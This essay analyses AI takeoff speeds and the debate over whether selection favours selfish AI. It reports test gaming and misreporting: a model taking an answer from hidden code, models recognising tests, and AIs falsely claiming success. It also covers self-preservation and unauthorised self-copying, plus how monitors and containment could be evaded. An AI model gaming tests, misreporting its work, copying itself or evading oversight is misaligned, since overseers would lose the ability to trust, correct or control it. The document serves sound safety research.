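If one laboratory doubles its pace and its rivals do not, it gains a year of ordinary progress on them every year. If they all double their pace, none gains on the others, but a rival needs half as long to match the leader's current score. METR examined only Anthropic, so its finding of faster progress does not show which of these is happening.

Public tests show small gaps between the leading laboratories. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports results from GDPx, a set of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026:

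| Model | Developer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

The ranking is sensitive to the effect of safety filters. SemiAnalysis says the filters held back Claude and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra comes first when the three areas where they intervened are excluded. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed less than half as many tasks as the leader, but every model failed at least 88% of the tasks, so this ratio is a poor guide to how many months behind DeepSeek's model is.

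A larger worry is that these comparisons cover only released products. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. A company with a decisive lead might keep its best model private, and public rankings would still show a close race. The narrow gaps are decent evidence that no laboratory was far ahead when it released its current products, but they cannot rule out that one has since pulled ahead with an unreleased model.

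### What appears in output

World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, which rules out the later part of the takeoff in Christiano's test but not the beginning. In the example where AI output triples every year, the economy is still growing by only 2% a year four years before it starts to double annually.

Productivity statistics can also lag behind a useful technology. Firms first spend time and money on training staff and reorganising work, and statisticians count much of that as a cost without counting what it creates. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI research could accelerate for some time with little effect on output if AI improves at the narrow skills that research needs, such as optimising code, while its broader economic abilities improve much less.

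AI companies' sales react sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. If AI output grew eightfold a year until it was a large part of the economy, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, because the first one-year doubling of economic output would begin when AI produced only a sixth as much as people.

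That extrapolation is probably too simple. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so their average growth rate rose partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which could happen without either company speeding up. Tenfold growth also becomes harder to sustain as a company gets bigger. Still, sales have grown fast enough that it is far from certain GDP would provide a long warning.

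### Speed, concentration and time to respond

Whether institutions can respond in time depends on how quickly they work as well as on how quickly AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to people having only an hour and forty minutes awake each day. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting. At ten times the pace, technology would advance as much during that notice as it now does in five months. If the current trend held, METR's time horizon would double nine times, growing about 500-fold, in the three years a parliament might take to pass a law.

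A longer takeoff gives people more chances to learn from weaker systems, but it may leave nobody in charge. Astral Codex Ten notes that in a slow takeoff governments would have warning, and political and economic competition would determine the result. In a fast one, the first project might have complete control over the process if it could control its AI. Technical safety work must therefore be ready beforehand if takeoff is sharp and local, while laws and agreements matter more if it is gradual and distributed.

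The public evidence from late 2026 fits a distributed takeoff better than a local one, but we can infer much less from it about whether takeoff will stay gradual. The table combines these two dimensions. Its times follow from the definition of each kind of takeoff and are not forecasts.

| Takeoff | Threat to control that comes first | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp and local | Control of a system: one project's AI becomes too capable for its developers to stop | Hours to weeks, and mostly for people inside the project |
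| Sharp and distributed | Control of the population: many powerful AIs spread before laboratories and governments can agree on limits | Weeks to months, so agreements must already exist |
| Gradual and local | Control of society's direction: the leading project's owners gain power over everyone else | Years, but rivals and governments can do less as the lead grows |
| Gradual and distributed | Control of society's direction: many firms and governments hand decisions to AI | Years to decades, but with no obvious moment to act |

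## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AI

In a distributed takeoff many AI systems would compete, and the ones that spread furthest would have the most influence. Hendrycks argues that these will tend to be selfish, even if most developers try to build kind ones. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread more than others.
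2. Competition leaves people less and less free to choose which ones spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that lead people and animals to help one another will mostly fail between AIs and people.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

Selfish again means spreading at others' expense, with or without intent. Hendrycks uses examples from animals, such as male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. Lions with a gene for kindness to all cubs would have fewer cubs of their own, so the gene would not last, whether or not any lion understood why.

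In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give their AIs goals along with limits. A careful company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and occasionally something more profitable, so it does slightly better on average and other companies copy it. Hendrycks expects similar advantages for AIs that merely appear useful, that have become inconvenient to switch off, or that gain money and influence.

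Few people dispute that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different systems, and even a model trained from scratch inherits designs, data and training methods from earlier ones. The claim that competition weakens human choice is harder to establish. Hendrycks supports it with the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities their developers had not predicted.

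At each step developers gave up some understanding for better performance. This shows that competition can override a preference for transparency, though a system that is hard to understand can still be harmless. Hendrycks also imagines leaders in a war who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of AI if they give it more autonomy, and are certain to be defeated if they don't. They might well take the risk, even though none of them wants an uncontrolled AI.

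### The Price equation and a worked example

In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes how any trait changes in a population, with no reference to genes. In words, the change in the average trait has two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and success at spreading, and the other is the average difference between parents and their descendants. In symbols:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *W*

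Here *z* is how strongly an individual has the trait, *w* is how many descendants it leaves, and *Z* and *W* are their population averages. Δ*z* is how much an individual's descendants differ from it in the trait, and E denotes the population average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants.

Suppose that 1% of AI systems claim to have completed tasks when they have failed. These systems, the carriers, have a *z* of 1, and all others have a *z* of 0. If carriers spread 5% faster per generation and always pass on the habit, the second part of the equation is zero. The first part is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 / 1.0005, so the carriers' share rises by about 0.05 percentage points in the first generation. When carriers make up half the population, their share rises by about 1.2 points in one generation, because *z* varies more across the population.

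The ratio of carriers to other systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so carriers reach half the population after about 94 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.05). If people delete 10% of the carriers in each generation, the factor becomes 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and carriers fall to about one system in 20,000 after 94 generations.

The faster the trait spreads, the more carriers people must remove, as with the farmer's weeds. Removing 4.8% of carriers per generation cancels a 5% advantage, but cancelling a 50% advantage requires removing a third of them.

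The second part of the equation covers changes between parent and descendant. If developers delete no AIs but retrain a tenth of the carriers' descendants to report failures honestly, this part is about −0.1 percentage points in the first generation. This loss is twice the gain from faster spread, so the habit becomes less common even though it still helps an AI to spread.

### Why AIs might not help people

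Animals and people often help one another, so selection does not always favour selfishness. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the usual mechanisms behind such help depend on conditions that AIs and people will not meet.

Kinship is the clearest case. According to Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings, *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a person, *r* is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough. Between identical copies of an AI, *r* is 1, so they should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks therefore expects kinship to make AIs favour one another over people. He adds that we are much more closely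 related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Reciprocity works between strangers if they are likely to meet again. In the simplest model, helping is worthwhile if the chance of another meeting exceeds *c* / *b*, where *b* is now the value of the returned favour. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, that chance must be above one in five. If *b* is only 0.5, no chance is high enough. Hendrycks thinks people will have too little to offer in return once AIs are far more capable than people, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. A good reputation would also be worth little, since it helps only if others have something to give.

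Selection between groups can also favour helpfulness, because cooperative groups may outcompete uncooperative ones. But Hendrycks argues that groups of AIs would do better without people in them. Competition between groups also tends to make them harsher towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops brutally.

One objection is that more intelligent AIs might become more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs choose to act on them. Any of these could be true, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three.

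Hendrycks's treatment of reciprocity overlooks the most valuable thing people can currently offer an AI, which is to copy it. Companies decide which models run on their chips, and that decision affects an AI's spread more than anything else. As long as people control copying, an AI that helps them gets copied in return, which is what Hendrycks means by fitness. People would have little left to offer only if AIs could copy themselves without permission, or if competition dictated which ones people copied.

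### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks is more hopeful about institutions. Weaker people often band together to stop a stronger one from dominating them. He proposes that AIs with different goals do the same, with human help, in what he calls an AI Leviathan. This would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the AIs colluded against people. Designers might reduce the risk of collusion by making AIs depend on people to function. Hendrycks admits that selection would work against this too, because an AI without that dependence would be more efficient.

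Hendrycks also proposes changes to individual systems. Developers could train an AI to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what to do. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and build tools that search a neural network for hidden plans. Hendrycks expects every such measure to miss some problems but thinks that several layers would miss fewer. This depends on the measures failing in different cases. If three checks each miss one bad AI in ten, together they miss one in a thousand when their errors are independent, but still one in ten when the same trick defeats all three.

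He also wants governments to regulate AI and cooperate to reduce competition. He advises against granting AIs rights for the next several decades, because people could then lose the power to remove dangerous variants.

### How many generations, and how exact the copies

Selection can be present and still be too weak to matter. Yudkowsky argued this about cases other than AI in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation, because competitors that pass on their characteristics will always be under selection. Yudkowsky wanted people to think about selection quantitatively. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, selection has large cumulative effects only if a trait stays strongly correlated with success over many generations,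 inheritance is accurate, new variation keeps appearing and births are frequent.

Accuracy matters because a trait disappears if descendants don't inherit it. The habit with a 5% advantage spreads only if more than 95.2% of carriers' descendants have it too. Digital copies of a model easily meet this condition. A successor trained from scratch may not, since the habit may depend on details of training that the company has changed. The habit could still return in every generation if the same incentives produced it each time, but the cause would then be training, not inheritance.

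Perfect copying creates the opposite problem, because natural selection requires variation and identical copies have none. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not make clear where new variants of AI would come from. In living cells, variation comes partly from copying errors, which are rare but never stop. AI developers, by contrast, mostly change their models on purpose.

The number of generations matters just as much. The habit needs 94 of them to reach half the population, which could take decades or days:

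| Length of one generation | Time for 94 generations |
|---|---|
| Six months | 47 years |
| One month | 8 years |
| One day | 3 months |
| One hour | 4 days |

Hendrycks expects that AIs could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a modification counts as a generation of selection only if better variants have time to spread more widely than worse ones. If customers take a month to notice which AI serves them better, making a thousand changes an hour does not speed up selection by customers. Faster selection would need a faster test of success, such as AIs competing directly for computing power.

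A larger advantage would also spread faster. If carriers doubled relative to other systems every generation, they would reach half the population in about seven generations, or three and a half years if each generation lasted six months. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong for small advantages among commercial models, but much weaker for large advantages or for AIs that compete at machine speed.

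### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but think we can infer little from this about what AI will become. They borrow the term "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes with small alterations. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, while others barely qualify. Most computer viruses, for example, spread at different rates but do not mutate, and empires grow and shrink without recognisable offspring.

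AI differs from textbook cases of natural selection because companies borrow ideas from their rivals as well as from their own earlier models. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixing of lines of descent weakens natural selection. That seems too strong, since bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. Hendrycks mentions the companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos. A trait that attracts users can likewise spread from one company's AI to another's without either company copying the other's model.

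The more important difference is that intelligent people direct the process. They predict some of a change's effects before making it and decide which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, as Lewontin requires. Yet selection made most breeds friendly, because people killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding. AI is still domesticated in this sense, since people choose which models to develop and release.

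On this basis they accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI meets the broad definition, which includes breeding, but then expects the selfishness that comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks had already discussed and rejected this distinction in an appendix, arguing that people who choose an AI to stay competitive are doing what competition requires, whatever they would ideally prefer. On that view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

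Hendrycks is right that a human choice can be almost automatic. A manager who must always buy the most profitable AI has no say in its other traits, so the process resembles natural selection. But profit may not reward the same traits as survival in the wild. Boudry and Friederich are right that the outcome depends on which traits succeed, and a market could reward honesty if customers noticed it and paid for it.

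Their evidence that markets can reward safety comes from aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies competed. Security failures at Pan Am before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that helped bankrupt the airline. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but to argue for regulation. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in about twenty years, under an agency that must approve every new aircraft design. Aviation's record is good evidence that competition under strict rules can improve safety, but much weaker evidence that competition alone can.

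### Selection for pleasing users

If people choose which AIs to copy, they will probably copy the ones they like. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had given this too little weight. He wanted a formal model, of the kind biologists and economists often build, before anyone put the probability of doom above 80%, as he said Hendrycks did. He thought it should allow for people copying and recommending AIs they like, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubted that everyone would choose ruthless AIs, since he does not look for ruthlessness in employees or research assistants.

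He also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. In theory, if an agent does not mind risk, an employer can get the best possible work from it by letting it keep the gains and bear the losses. But such a contract works only if the AI wants something the employer can offer and cannot simply take it.

A simple model shows that an AI can please users more without serving them better. Suppose two AIs each complete 90 tasks out of 100. One admits its ten failures, while the other claims success every time, and users discover two of the ten false claims. If users copy AIs in proportion to their apparent successes, the honest AI scores 90 and the dishonest one scores 98. The dishonest AI therefore spreads almost 9% faster and grows from 1% to half of the population in 54 generations.

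Users can reverse this by punishing the lies they discover. If each discovered lie takes five successes off an AI's score, the dishonest AI scores 88 and loses. In general, the penalty must exceed (1 − *d*) / *d* successes, where *d* is the share of lies that users discover. This threshold is one success if they discover half the lies and 99 if they discover one in a hundred. Cowen's assumption that people copy what pleases them is therefore compatible with either the honest or the dishonest AI winning.

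In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that AI has been shaped by selection for what users demand. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so evolution gave them drives to survive and to compete for resources. An AI produces answers for its users, and if its electricity fails, it stops without trying to restore the supply. Heylighen sees nothing in its training or its market that would make it want power. He expects selection to favour AIs that are submissive or sycophantic (too eager to please).

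That is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will have the drives of an animal. It works less well against Hendrycks, whose definition of selfishness does not require an AI to want anything. An AI that spreads by telling people what they like to hear is selfish in his sense if they end up worse off. Hendrycks lists sycophancy among the behaviours that current training could encourage. He and Heylighen therefore partly agree about which AIs will spread, although Heylighen calls such AIs the opposite of selfish.

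Heylighen cites publications from 2025 and 2026 on people who became paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots had encouraged their thinking, but he offers no measurements of sycophancy. These cases suggest that an AI can please people while harming them, but they do not establish how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. Heylighen also warns that once people treat a measure as a target, it stops being a reliable measure of what they value, a warning that applies to users' approval.

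Part of the dispute comes from how broadly Hendrycks defines selfishness. He includes an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker without a job, so a power loom would seem to count as well. On this definition, his conclusion is likely to be true but not very alarming. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower sense for advanced AI, in which a selfish system has its own continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. That would be alarming, but flattery and lost jobs are poor evidence that such selfishness will evolve. Flattery could still make an AI harder to remove, because people who depend on it for company may refuse to switch it off even after it becomes dangerous.

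### What breeders can see and what they want

Domestication works only if breeders can recognise the trait they want to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer the worry that nobody understands neural networks by pointing out that people bred animals and plants for millennia without understanding genetics. But those breeders could see whether a dog bit someone. Hidden traits caused more trouble, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. Likewise, once AI developers have seen a fault, they can correct it without understanding it. In the plain-language version of his paper with Friederich, Boudry notes that companies rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide or try to persuade a journalist to leave his spouse.

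An AI that behaves well only during tests is like a dog that bites only when the breeder is away. Hendrycks compares it to Volkswagen's cars, whose software changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models often recognise tests, so AI developers already have reason to worry about this. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, but recognising the test removes one obstacle to doing so.

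People can also see that a model succeeded without seeing how. METR was checking for cheating when it caught GPT-5.6 Sol taking an answer from hidden source code. A customer who saw only a correct answer would have had no reason to complain and might have recommended the model to others.

Removing detectable faults may let undetectable ones spread. In the earlier population, 1% of AIs falsely claim success. Suppose that one in ten of these carriers does so in ways that no test reveals. People delete 10% of the detectable carriers in each generation, so these become rare. The undetectable ones keep their 5% advantage and reach half the population after about 141 generations, instead of 94. Test results would keep improving while the problem grew. The example assumes that hiding brings no disadvantage and that nobody improves the tests.

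Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to an argument about scheming AIs, but it doesn't apply to the undetectable carriers, which have no selfish motives to conceal. Natural selection produced a green tree pit viper that looks like a vine without any snake first deciding to deceive birds.

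They also object that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. This objection is stronger. Developers would have about 70 years to improve their tests before the undetectable carriers made up half the population if each generation took six months, but only six days if it took an hour.

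The breeding argument also requires that breeders want docility. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction. Boudry argues in the plain-language version that even hostile states would not want an AI that turned against its makers. He is probably right, but a guard dog that obeys its owner can still bite the neighbours. Similarly, a company might want an AI that is always honest with its managers and very good at misleading regulators. Selective breeding therefore protects owners from rebellion much better than it protects other people from the owners' AI.

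### If AIs reproduced without supervision

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AIs that copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Selection could then make the AIs seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral, and agree that such AIs, if superintelligent, could be a grave danger to human societies.

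Domesticated cattle still kick and struggle when in distress, even after people have bred them for docility for thousands of years. Boudry takes this as a sign that an instinct for self-preservation is hard to breed out once evolution has produced it. If today's AI has no such instinct, developers have an easier task than cattle breeders had, but they might not be able to remove the instinct if AI acquired it.

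Boudry and Friederich are less sure that selection among such AIs would remain blind. Intelligent AIs might design their own successors, and an AI far cleverer than any person would have little reason to leave its development to chance. Hendrycks is more pessimistic about AIs that can edit their own values. Some might choose to value beauty or friendship, but those that valued only their own spread would outcompete them, an outcome he calls fitness convergence. Foresight would not solve this problem unless the AIs could also agree to limit competition. A single AI in charge could decide to limit it, but a thousand rivals would be under the same pressure as competing companies.

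The philosophers Boudry and Friederich say they changed their minds in opposite directions while working on the paper. Friederich is now less worried that evolution will produce selfish AI, though he still fears other disasters. Boudry now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Both still reject Hendrycks's claim that market competition is likely to produce selfish AI while people control which systems reproduce.

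## Breeding or ecosystem: when AI systems could evolve on their own

Domestication protects people only while they decide which AI systems reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask how people could lose that power. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may emerge soon.

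Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that an auditor could check:

- **Replication:** the system can start new instances by itself.
- **Heredity:** new instances keep the prompts, memories, tools or code of earlier ones.
- **Variation:** rewriting, retraining or merging produces different versions.
- **Selection:** rewards, tests, sales or survival make some versions more common than others.
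- **Access:** the system can use browsers, cloud computers or other means of acting on the world.

A chatbot that only answers questions has few of these properties. An agent that saves notes, rewrites its own tools and rents computers could have all five, even if it is no more intelligent than the chatbot. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to assess both how capable a system is and whether it can become a lineage.

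### Who decides which versions spread

Developers already use methods that fit the breeder scenario, in which people choose the test of success and control the copying. Promptbreeder repeatedly alters the instructions for a language model and keeps the versions that work best. The Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar with AI agents that write software. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests it on coding problems. A successful change can also make later agents better at changing code.

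Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody sets the test. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the blog version of his Quillette article, replies that people still choose the coding problems, and these largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right that an agent can improve itself without escaping human selection. The two scenarios differ in who selects and who copies:

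| System | What varies | What decides which versions spread | Who copies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Instructions for a model | Scores on chosen tasks | The researchers' program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | Scores on coding problems | The researchers' program |
| Open-weight models | Models and add-ons to them | The preferences of many users | Users |
| Tierra, a digital ecosystem from 1990 | Short programs | Competition for memory and processor time | The programs themselves |

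The two sides disagree most about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues think these already look more like ecology than breeding, because anyone can copy and modify them, and a platform may favour versions that hold attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and their different tastes made the varieties less likely to all end up alike. If a platform breeds addictive AI, he blames the platform's owners, just as he would blame a tobacco company for addictive cigarettes.

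This is a good reason not to call open-weight models feral. But it does not show that anyone could reverse the result, since each farmer controls only his own seed.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI is risky in a way that breeding livestock is not. Breeding cows for more milk does not help them escape, but breeding AI for intelligence narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people control it. Boudry counters that chess computers have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose chess moves, while an agent that writes code and operates other computers could use greater skill to get around restrictions if it had a reason to. Boudry's underlying point still holds, because becoming more skilled does not give an agent that reason.

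Breeders also judge an AI by its behaviour, which Müller and colleagues say limits the search for rare but catastrophic failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. With ten million uses a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures.

### What evolved in small digital worlds

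The experimental evidence for the ecosystem scenario starts with Tierra, a simulated computer built by Tom Ray. According to *The artificial life lesson*, Ray was a biology student working on rainforest vines in the late 1970s when a stranger mentioned that a computer program could copy itself. Ray saw that copying with mutation could produce a new tree of life, and about a decade later he built Tierra to test the idea. Its programs were strings of instructions from a set of about thirty. Ray started with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He made the copying slightly unreliable and cleared out old programs as memory filled up, but he set no goal for the programs.

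Shorter programs took less time to copy. A parasite of only 45 instructions soon appeared that lacked the code for copying and used a neighbour's. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that hosts then evolved resistance, and that new parasites exploited the old ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

A later system, Avida, keeps each program in its own protected memory and rewards it for solving logic problems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how one of Avida's creators, Charles Ofria, accidentally produced programs that behaved differently during a test. Ofria wanted to study evolution without any increase in copying speed, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds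 eventually rose anyway. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs and that the surviving programs stopped copying whenever they received them, so they passed the test but copied quickly outside it.

Ofria next gave the test random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the main environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors had.

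These programs had no intentions, so the experiment counters the objection that an AI must already be selfish before it can deceive anyone. It also shows how a test can favour whatever passes it. But Ray and Ofria built copying and mutation into their worlds, and the programs were tiny and went through many generations. Large models are expensive to run, and exact copies of them do not mutate. The experiments therefore show what selection can produce once it operates, but very little about how soon it could operate on large models.

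### Selection among language models

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on an actual language model. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each problem. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. Bankrupt agents dropped out, and the model rewrote the prompts of profitable agents to make replacements.

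In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. A third group had no money at all, and two agents chosen at random dropped out each round. The averages over ten runs were as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy in first and last rounds | Tokens per problem in first and last rounds |
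|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| No selection | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also reasoned less, although nobody rewarded inaccuracy. The agents could not have planned this, since they did not know the payment rules and received no feedback. In eight of that market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent.

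The results from the market with fines are less clear. Accuracy ended significantly higher there than in the group without selection, and Pilgrim and colleagues attribute that difference to selection, but they could not do the same for the increase in tokens. Accuracy also seemed to rise without selection, though not significantly, so some of the improvement may have come from how the model rewrote prompts.

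This experiment is closer to breeding than to an ecosystem, because the researchers set the prices and their software made the copies. It still weakens Boudry's reassurance about breeding, since people can control reproduction completely and yet get a trait they did not choose. But no real customer would keep buying arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result is a better guide to markets where buyers cannot easily check the answers.

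### Why AI might evolve faster than life

Biological evolution depends on useful mutations arising, and an animal cannot pass on most of what it learns. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit what its predecessors learned and improve itself by design. An agent that found a better way to search a database could write it into the code of all its descendants. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals passed on traits they acquired during life.

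AI systems can also reuse parts that already work. Developers can add small trained modules, called adapters, to a model, or merge two models into one, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from each other. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might work out which function it needs to survive and then find existing code that provides it.

Müller and colleagues are probably right that this would produce useful variants faster than random mutation. It would not speed up every part of evolution, because a new version still needs time to be tested and to spread. Such systems would not need general intelligence either. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to earlier life without any intelligence. Müller and colleagues therefore think that AI complex enough to evolve further complexity may be a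 more important milestone than AI that matches people at every task.

### Why limits on copying may select for evasion

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to contain evolving AI to select for resistance in the same way, unless the attempts are 100% effective. However, imperfect containment can sometimes be enough. Suppose a million copies of an AI are spreading without permission, and each copy that people fail to remove leaves two copies in the next generation. If people remove 99% every generation, the population falls to 20,000, then 400, then 8, and soon dies out. Removing only 60% would also eliminate the population eventually, but it would produce about four million new copies first, compared with about 20,000 at 99%.

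Each new copy is another chance for evasion to arise. The odds of at least one copy that nobody can detect are:

| Share removed each generation | If one new copy in a million evades detection | If one in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 87% |
| 60% | 98% | almost 100% |

Quick and thorough removal can therefore work even if imperfect, as long as evasion is rare. But an AI that could design its own escape might make evasion much more common, so inherited improvements and ready-made code matter for control as well as speed.

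Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. Their more specific proposals include human approval before an AI deploys or hosts itself, records of where adapters and merged models came from, and routine tests for deception. Rana and Singh would add a ban on agents obtaining cloud computers on their own, and signed agent versions that developers can revoke.

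In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues defend early action by quoting the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that governments must plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes further than the declaration, which leaves room to weigh costs. Requiring approval before an AI agent rents a computer would probably be cheap. But controlling all copying would mean monitoring privately owned computers, since people have already downloaded many open-weight models.

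### How close present systems are

The UK AI Security Institute has separately tested the skills an AI model would need to copy itself. In its RepliBench tests, models did well at tasks such as renting cloud computers and writing programs that spread, but had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods. The institute cautioned that success in simplified tests did not show that a model could complete the whole sequence in real conditions. Later experiments, including the unauthorised self-copying that Müller and colleagues cited in July 2026, combined more of these steps.

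Evolution requires both copying and inherited differences that affect how many copies survive. An agent that improves its own code but leaves no descendants is not evolving. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* makes this distinction, and argues that computers cannot become humans' successors unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it.

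An AI could evolve without meeting that requirement. A virus cannot reproduce without a host's cells, and an evolving AI could likewise depend on data centres that people build and power. It could not outlast those people, but it could do considerable harm in the meantime.

Hardware is still a serious obstacle. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and running it takes at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, one copy costs about $210,000 a year. A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, whose owners could trace the unpaid bills, network traffic and electricity use.

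A smaller model would be cheaper and easier to hide, though probably less capable. An AI lineage might also spread without moving a model. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents inherited only a prompt, while the model stayed on Anthropic's computers. Such a lineage would need very little storage, but the company running the model could cut it off.

Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security firms, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones. He notes that viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In his view, feral AI would threaten human survival only if it improved so fast that nobody could respond.

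The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders can contain self-copying software. It is weaker evidence that they can contain software that evolves, since most computer viruses do not mutate, as Boudry and Friederich themselves observed. Parasites are also an imperfect comparison, because killing every host usually destroys the parasite, while an AI that could maintain its own power supply and chips, which no existing AI can do, could survive without humans.

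### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

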